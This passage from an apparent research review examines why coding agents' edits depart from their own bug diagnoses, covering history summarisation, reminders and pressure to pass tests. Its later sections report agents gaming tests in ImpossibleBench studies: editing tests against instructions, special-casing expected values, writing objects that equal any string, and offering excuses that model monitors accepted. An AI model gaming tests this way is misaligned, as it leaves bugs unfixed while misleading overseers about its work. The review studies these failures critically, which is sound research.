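Kim and colleagues go further and conclude that longer runs do not make corruption more probable. Their percentages can't show this because they are shares of failed runs. Suppose that 50 of 500 short runs fail and 200 of 500 long runs fail, and that the agent had lost a near-correct fix in 5 of the short failures and 20 of the long ones. Corruption then occurs in 10% of failures in both groups, but in 1% of all short runs and 4% of all long ones. Measuring the risk would also require counting the successful runs in which the agent wrote a good fix and kept it.

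They attribute the corrupted fixes to "overconfident refinement". The flat rate doesn't establish that either, because evidence against one cause isn't evidence for another, and run length doesn't measure the agent's confidence. A slip broke the fix in django-15277. GPT-5 improved when told that a file was relevant, which points to doubt rather than overconfidence.

The median gap between the near-correct edit and the edit that spoiled it was 6 steps. Even a scaffold that shows the model only its last ten turns would include an edit made 6 steps earlier, so in a typical case the near-correct edit was probably still in the input, though the model may have made little use of it. The gap doesn't count the steps between the diagnosis and the near-correct edit, so the diagnosis could be much older.

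Some gaps were longer, including 14 steps in django-15277 and 22 in matplotlib-20859. In django-15277 the agent made the same fix twice, so it may have forgotten the first attempt. Kim and colleagues report a strong correlation (0.77) between gap length and run length across 64 runs. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a gap can't be longer than the run it occurs in.

### Drifting away from the right line

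*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence that irrelevant material can distract an agent. The researchers ran PatchAgent, an existing repair agent, ten times on each security bug in a set of C and C++ programs, then examined the 24 bugs it never fixed.

For 9 of these bugs, PatchAgent never found the place that the developers' patch changes. For another 9, it examined the right line and then edited somewhere else. For example, it identified where to fix a memory error in the spelling checker hunspell, then patched a nearby location. For the remaining 6, it stayed on the right line, but its patches did not compile or did not stop the crash.

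Wang, Basque and colleagues attribute the drift to long call chains, unrelated source files and stray snippets that had built up in the input. This is plausible, but the sample is small and consists only of bugs that the agent failed to fix in ten attempts. Successful runs may contain just as much irrelevant code. The study would need to compare successful and failed runs to show that the clutter caused the drift.

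An agent may also have examined the right line, decided it was harmless and edited elsewhere, in which case its edit followed a wrong diagnosis. Only cases like hunspell, where the agent had identified the right location, are likely to be divergences between diagnosis and edit, and the count of 9 does not separate them from the other cases.

The researchers' own agent, Kumushi, starts with a ranked list of 20 suspect functions to keep the model focused on relevant code. It produced patches that passed the automated checks for 85% of 178 bugs, against 72% for PatchAgent. However, Kumushi also finds suspect functions differently, by running many variants of the input that caused the crash. The improvement may therefore come from a more accurate list rather than from showing the model less irrelevant code.

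### Hiding old output or summarising the history

Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 varied how much of its own history a coding agent could read. They mainly measured how many tasks the agent resolved and what the runs cost, not whether its edits agreed with an earlier diagnosis, so they test the three explanations only indirectly.

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, ran SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified with three ways of handling the history. In the first, the model always received the full history. In the second, the scaffold hid all tool output older than ten turns but kept every thought and action. In the third, a model summarised 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten unchanged. The table shows the percentage of tasks resolved.

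| Model | Full history | Old output hidden | History summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 53.4 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4 | 36.4 | 31.4 |

In a preliminary test, tool output made up about 84% of the text in an average turn. If old output often drew agents away from their diagnoses, hiding it should have helped. Hiding it raised the success rate by 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points in three comparisons and lowered it by 2 and 4 points in the other two. Only the 4-point drop was statistically significant.

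Comparing the last two columns gives a rough test of whether losing the diagnosis matters. If the scaffold hides old output, the model can still read all its earlier thoughts, including the diagnosis. If the scaffold summarizes instead, the summary may omit the diagnosis. Summaries did clearly worse only for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking. In the other four rows, the two methods were within one point.

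This test is weak because a good summary would keep the diagnosis. The first summary also came only after 31 turns, so many runs may have ended before it or soon after. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may use long histories better.

Summarizing the history made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries, 50 with the full history and 44 with old output hidden. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary can hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. An agent that can't see why an earlier idea failed may also try it again.

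Hiding too much tool output can reduce an agent's success even when all its thoughts stay visible. On 50 tasks in OpenHands, a ten-turn window sharply reduced success, and the researchers had to widen it to 58 turns to match the results obtained with summaries. They think OpenHands needs a larger window because it keeps failed retries in the history. In these runs, the agent could still read its diagnosis but lacked evidence from its tools.

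### Comparing actions before and after a summary

The best test of whether an agent's behaviour changes right after a summary used a task other than bug fixing. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents operate simulated apps through their APIs. They gave the agent different versions of its history at the same decision point and sampled 24 next actions for each version.

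They then measured how far each set of actions differed from what the agent did with its full history, using the total variation distance:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

Here p(a) and q(a) are the shares of samples in which the agent chose action a under the two histories. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets of samples have no action in common. Min and colleagues corrected the distance for random variation in the samples.

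The shortened versions all included the effects of an earlier summary but treated newer events differently. The distance was 0.149 when the agent could read the newer events in full, 0.233 when a new summary covered them and 0.289 when they were missing. Summarising the newer events therefore shifted the agent's behaviour about 60% as far as removing them did: (0.233 − 0.149) / (0.289 − 0.149) = 0.6.

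The researchers also let the agent continue for up to five actions from 590 points where a summary had replaced part of its history. From the same starting state, about 11 more of every 100 first actions were blocked or failed with the new summary than with the original text. The agent also repeated earlier calls more often.

These results fit the prediction of a jump after a summary. They don't show that the summaries omitted important facts, because the agent may instead have ignored or misread facts that were there. Min and colleagues say that their experiments do not fully separate these possibilities. AppWorld agents can also look up most lost information again, but a coding agent can't look up a diagnosis that existed only in its reasoning.

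The same design would work for bug fixing. Researchers could restart a coding agent shortly after it has stated a diagnosis and give it the full history, a summary, or a summary with the diagnosis added word for word. A reader who doesn't know which version the agent received would judge whether its next edit follows from the diagnosis. If edits followed from the diagnosis less often with the summary than with the full history, and adding the diagnosis reversed that drop, the summary had probably lost or blurred the diagnosis.

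### Keeping earlier reasoning in view

Some developers keep the native chain of thought in the model's input so that the model can build on its earlier conclusions. MiniMax (2025) reports that its M2 model resolved 69.4% of SWE-bench Verified with its earlier reasoning kept and 67.2% with it dropped. Chance could easily produce that difference, about 11 tasks in 500, in a single run of each version. The difference was much larger on Tau², a benchmark of customer-service conversations, where M2 scored 87 with its earlier reasoning and 64 without it.

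Coding agents may depend less on their earlier reasoning because partial fixes stay in the repository and the model can still see its past actions. But an edit doesn't show why the agent made it, so the agent may lose the reason for a fix that is still in the code.

Keeping all the reasoning appeared to hurt a small model's performance. Lian and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B resolved 12.42% of SWE-bench Verified when it kept its full reasoning history and 15.83% when it discarded it. They limited the input to 65,536 tokens, so the extra reasoning may have crowded out other text or ended some runs early. Their system, which keeps the latest reasoning in full and a short digest of each older step, reached 24.1%. It also received special training, so the improvement can't be attributed to the digests alone.

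### Reminding the agent

If the diagnosis is still in the input but has little influence, repeating it should help. *From Plan to Action* tested something similar in SWE-agent by repeating the scaffold's general plan every five steps. It reports that all four models tested resolved more tasks with the reminders, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan noticeably better. The other three may have improved for some reason other than recovering a forgotten plan. The reminders also contained nothing about the agent's own diagnosis.

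*Second Thought* (2026) comes closer to reminding the agent of its own findings. While the agent works, parallel branches of reasoning prepare advice, and one of them restates constraints from earlier in the run. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on SWE-bench Pro, the plain agent resolved 48.7% of tasks, compared with 46.0% when only the reminder branch was added. The full system resolved 52.0%, compared with 48.0% when the reminder branch was removed. Reminders may therefore help only when the agent also checks its next action against them, although differences this small could be partly due to chance.

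Reminders can also make an agent stick to a wrong diagnosis. An agent that keeps rereading its first explanation may follow it more consistently but submit a worse patch, so an experiment on reminders should measure both agreement with the diagnosis and the share of tasks resolved.

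## Pressure to make tests pass

An agent can abandon a diagnosis that is still in its context. For example, it might correctly trace wrong invoice totals to a rounding function and try a fix that leaves a test failing. It might then add a special case for the one amount in the test, which makes the test pass but leaves most other invoices wrong.

Reminding this agent of its diagnosis would probably do little, because it hasn't forgotten it. Passing the test became a second goal, and the quickest edit that achieves it leaves the cause of the failure unfixed. But a failing test can also reveal that a diagnosis or a fix is wrong, so a change of approach after a failure doesn't by itself show that pressure caused a divergence.

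### The predicted steps and an experiment

Pressure to make tests pass would appear in a log as a correct diagnosis, then a failed test, then an edit that produces the result the test checks without removing the diagnosed cause. Steps 4 to 6 of the constructed log fit this pattern, because the agent had correctly blamed `add` but rewrote `total` when its script still printed the wrong figure.

The agent might have made the same edit for another reason, such as doubt about its diagnosis. Researchers could test this by restarting an agent many times from just after a correct diagnosis and varying only the tests it can see.

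| Tests the agent can see | Prediction if tests cause the divergence |
|---|---|
| None | Few edits conflict with the diagnosis |
| Tests that a correct fix passes | Some edits do, mostly after a first attempt fails |
| A test that no correct fix can pass | Many edits do |

A reader who doesn't know which tests the agent saw would judge the edits to the source code. Edits to the tests need to be counted separately, because an agent can fix the cause it diagnosed and also rewrite a test.

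### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) ran something close to this experiment in *ImpossibleBench*. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 short programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In the one-off version, the model changed one expected value, so a test requiring 4 might require 5 instead. In the conflicting version, it kept the original test and added a contradictory copy, so the same call had to return both 4 and 5. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with the developers' fix or with no fix.

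The agents could read and edit the tests. They could submit up to ten times, and the scaffold reported any failed tests after each submission. Their instructions were to follow the task description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. A pass therefore means the agent either altered a test or wrote code that violates the description. Zhong and colleagues call the share of passes the cheating rate.

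GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are from August 2025, so current models may behave quite differently.

The researchers also varied the conditions. The table shows the cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, in percent.

| Change | Model | Before | After |
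|---|---|---|---|
| Looser instructions | GPT-5 | 54 | 66 |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50 | 55 |
| Several submissions with feedback instead of one | Average of all models | 33 | 38 |
| An option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 | 54 | 9 |
| | o3 | 49 | 12 |

Giving agents a way to end the run without passing made the largest difference. Agents already had standard instructions to stop at a flawed test, but the scaffold kept prompting them for another submission. With the option to end the run, GPT-5 and o3 rarely forced a flawed test to pass, so much of the pressure on these two models came from the repeated prompts and not from the test alone. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

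Feedback after failed submissions raised the average by only five points. This only weakly approximates a comparison of hidden and visible test results, because agents allowed one submission could still run the tests themselves.

When the researchers hid the tests completely, the cheating rate fell almost to zero. That drop was largely inevitable, since an agent can hardly match a wrong value it has never seen. It is not evidence that the agents' edits followed their diagnoses more closely, because an agent working without tests may still patch a symptom, and the patch would fail the altered test.

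Wording mattered most on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions, which asked the agent to follow the description and also pass all the tests, and 1% of the time under the strictest. The agent could not satisfy the loosest instructions, so some of that cheating may reflect a choice between two conflicting instructions. But GPT-5 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions no longer mentioned passing the tests.

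### Whether a correct diagnosis came first

Zhong and colleagues sorted the passing runs by method but did not record what the agents believed about the bug before the edit, so their rates do not measure how often edits departed from the agents' own diagnoses.

In many runs, the edits to the source code may have been faithful to the model's diagnosis. On the conflicting tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by changing the tests, which they did in over 79% of their passes. In one example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the altered test wrongly required two references to the same class to be different. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the check and explained why the two must be identical. It disobeyed the instruction to leave the tests alone, but its edit matched its correct judgment that the test was wrong.

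Other passes are better candidates for edits that depart from the agent's diagnosis. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as recognising the test and returning a special answer. When a Django test required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrapped the value in a class that counts as equal to any string. It wrote in a code comment that this was "to satisfy tests expecting flexible equality". The comment shows the purpose of the edit, but not whether the agent had stated a correct diagnosis earlier.

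The conflicting tasks are more informative here than the one-off tasks. An agent can pass a one-off test by misreading the task and implementing the wrong behaviour, but no reading of the task would let it pass two contradictory tests.

A misreading may explain what Claude Opus 4.1 did on another Django task. The task was to replace the outdated database options `db` and `passwd` with `database` and `password`. The altered test required the outdated value to take priority when a user supplied both. The agent knew which options the task called for, but wrote that the test reflected what the code currently supported and that the fix should maintain backward compatibility. It then gave the outdated option priority. An annotator could call this a poorly reasoned revision or an excuse for passing the test, and Zhong and colleagues say they cannot tell which it was.

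Claude Opus 4 also accepted the excuse when it read the log as a monitor. Across the SWE-bench tasks, model monitors caught 42% to 65% of the cheating runs. A model that labels divergences would face a similar problem, because an agent can give a plausible reason for an edit even when its diagnosis does not support the edit.

Agents also cheated more often on tasks that were easier in their original form, which fits the idea that they often understood the bug first. If they had cheated only because they couldn't find the cause, they would probably have cheated more often on the harder tasks. But this evidence is indirect, because an agent that can easily repair a piece of code can probably also rig it easily.

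### Fixes that fit only the failing test

A correct test can also lead to a bad edit, because it checks only some of the cases that matter. Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (*From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, 2025) studied regression bugs, in which a change to a program breaks something that used to work. They asked GPT-4o to repair 150 of these bugs in Java, with or without a conversation that reported test failures to the model. In some conditions they also showed it the change that had introduced the bug. They then judged which of the patches that passed the tests were correct.

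| What GPT-4o received | Patches that passed | Correct patches | Correct share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test feedback | 35 | 13 | 37% |
| Test feedback | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| The earlier change, no test feedback | 51 | 21 | 41% |
| The earlier change and test feedback | 72 | 29 | 40% |

When the model could not see the change that caused the bug, feedback added 25 passing patches but only 5 correct ones. Ho and colleagues suggest that the model fitted its patches to the tests. The share of passing patches that were correct fell from 37% to 30%, which could be due to chance, but the increase in passing patches clearly overstates the improvement. When the model could see the change, feedback did not noticeably lower this share.

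One of the bugs comes close to the predicted pattern. A program wrote the fraction of a second at the wrong position in a timestamp, and the correct fix was to change a 30 to 29 in the calculation of that position. GPT-4o used the failure message to find the exact line, then replaced the calculation with a value that is right only when the fraction has nine digits. The patch passed the test but failed for shorter fractions. However, GPT-4o may never have worked out that the 30 was one too high, even though it found the right line.

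In another case, the library cron-utils had stopped accepting time ranges that wrap around, such as seconds 20 to 10, because a developer had added a strict range check to five fields. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o consistently mistook the failure for an off-by-one error and lowered the upper limits of other ranges from 32 to 31 and from 13 to 12, although the original limits were intentional. The few patches that removed the strict check also lowered these limits, which broke something else.

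The models' diagnosis was wrong, but these edits followed from it, so they are not divergences. The models went wrong one step earlier, when they used the test result to work out the cause. A log of such a run would show a failing test followed by a bad edit, and so would a log of a run in which the agent gave up a correct diagnosis. To tell the two apart, an annotator has to check what the agent believed about the cause before the test failed.

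Both models are old, and they repaired code in a conversation instead of exploring a repository. The results show how a test can mislead a model, but not how often this happens to current agents.

### Tests that the agent writes itself

In an ordinary SWE-bench run, the tests that decide the result are hidden from the agent, and it often writes its own scripts to reproduce the bug. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) examines these scripts in SWE-bench Verified runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It compares SWE-agent, where the model chooses each step, with Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence.

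The scripts triggered the bug in 41% to 57% of the tasks. For SWE-agent, 17% to 26% of patches passed the agent's own script but failed the benchmark's tests, compared with 4% to 5% for Agentless. Ceka and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the fixed sequence. But Agentless patches also tended to pass its own scripts less often, which lowers the rate even if the patches that pass are no more reliable.

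The researchers call such patches overfitted. Some may be divergences, in which the agent knew the cause but wrote an edit that did just enough to make its script pass. In others, the agent may have misunderstood the bug and written both the script and the edit to fit that misunderstanding, so the edit is consistent with its diagnosis. The counts include both kinds, as well as correct patches that a flawed benchmark test rejected.

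In a separate experiment, Ceka and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write 30 test scripts for each of 50 issues, with and without information about the relevant files and functions. With the information, 697 of 1,500 scripts reproduced the bug, up from 614 without it. The effect varied by issue: successes rose from 1 to 30 out of 30 on one sympy issue but fell from 17 to 9 on one Django issue. An agent that has looked in the wrong place is therefore more likely to write a script that misses the bug, and may then wrongly take a passing result as evidence that its fix works.

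Ceka and colleagues also found that agents resolved far fewer tasks when the benchmark had two to five tests for the bug than when it had at most one, although the two groups were similarly difficult. They interpret this as evidence that more tests prevent superficial fixes. But the agents never saw these tests, so the finding shows that stricter grading rejects more patches, not that extra tests changed how the agents edited.

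### Passing after disorderly work

If agents often edit in response to failing tests without understanding the cause, some should eventually pass by trial and error. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for such passes in *AgentLens*, using 1,815 OpenHands runs of eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They classed 122 of the 1,136 passing runs (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", which they describe as runs that succeeded through regression cycles, blind retries, missing verification or work in a disorderly sequence.

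Their program first labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. It then merges five other passing runs of the same task into a graph of known successful routes and scores the run against it:

q = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stages + 0.12 × stage order + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome

Each part ranges from 0 to 100. Coverage, stages, stage order and alignment measure how closely the run resembles the successful routes. Coherence measures whether the run moves forward without backtracking or blind retries. The outcome is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A passing run that scores below 47 is a Lucky Pass.

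The score does not depend on what the agent wrote about the cause or on whether its patch removed that cause. An agent that reads, edits and tests in order can still patch only a symptom, and one that makes mistakes along the way can still reach the right fix. For example, GPT-5.2-Codex got a Lucky Pass on a matplotlib task after it searched the wrong directory and reread files, but its final edit was correct.

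The program also divided the Lucky Passes into five groups.

| Group | Runs | Runs with no verification step |
|---|---|---|
| A very short run without any check | 19 | 19 |
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 | 17 |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 18 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 1 |
| A valid but unusual approach | 15 | 2 |

Of the 122 runs, 57 had no verification step. If the labels are right, those agents ran no tests, so a failing test during the run cannot have prompted their edits. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 very short runs. Sahoo and colleagues report that 94.3% of Lucky Passes had missing verification. That label apparently includes runs that did some checking, but less than the successful routes.

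Two of the behaviours in the description of Lucky Passes were more common in the highest-scoring runs. Regression loops occurred in 18.0% of Lucky Passes and 47.6% of the highest-scoring runs, and blind retries occurred in 39.3% and 44.5%, respectively. The highest-scoring runs were longer, so they had more room for both. Blind retries wasted more steps in Lucky Passes, however, with an average of 11.4 compared with 2.7 in the highest-scoring runs.

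Incomplete implementation is the group closest to patching a symptom. Sahoo and colleagues describe these 41 runs as partial fixes that passed because the tests were too weak. But the program selected the runs by comparing their actions with the successful routes, without checking what the patches left unfixed.

The example given of a Lucky Pass casts doubt on the label. On a task from the Python library requests, GPT-5.3-Codex read some code, wrote a script to reproduce the bug and stopped, without editing the source. Such a run should not pass tests that fail on the original code, so either the log is missing an edit or the tests passed without a fix. The same task accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes, so the problem could affect more than one run.

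Lucky Passes are still a reasonable place to look for divergences, especially the 25 runs in which the agent made repeated attempts and did check its work. An annotator would have to read what the agent said about the cause before each attempt.

### Tests that correct the agent

Test feedback also often leads to better fixes. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on the unaltered SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and hiding the tests lowered it. The researchers found agents altering tests or writing special cases even when a correct fix would have passed, so some of those passes were not genuine.

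Ho and colleagues describe a clearer correction. GPT-4o first wrote a partial fix for a bug that made a program supply a piece of debugging information even when debugging was off. After the test failed, the model worked out from the failure message that the program should supply the information only when debugging was on. Its next edit followed from this more precise diagnosis and was correct.

Agents can also fail because they don't test enough. *SWE-Trail* describes an issue in a Rust project on which every earlier failed run had made an edit and then kept reading code without running any tests. When the researchers' system detected this situation in a new run, the agent proposed several next actions, and the system briefly tried both further reading and running the tests from the same point. It continued with the tests because they produced more useful evidence. Pressure from test results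 during the run cannot explain the earlier failures, since those agents ran no tests after their edits.

One issue isn't enough to tell how common this is, but in some pairs of attempts in the study's audit, the first difference was also in how the agents checked their work. Zhao and colleagues also found that agents in failed runs responded to error signals less often.

The choice of test matters too. Ceka and colleagues report that agents resolved a larger share of tasks when they ran at least one test file that the benchmark later used to check for new breakage. This is only a correlation, but a plausible explanation is that an edit that satisfies one script is less likely to pass tests of the surrounding features. Among runs with any existing tests, the agent MASAI chose a relevant file in only 4% of cases and Agentless in 45%, while AutoCodeRover ran the whole test suite by default.

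Even the right test does not help if the agent explains the result away, as it did at step 8 of the constructed log.
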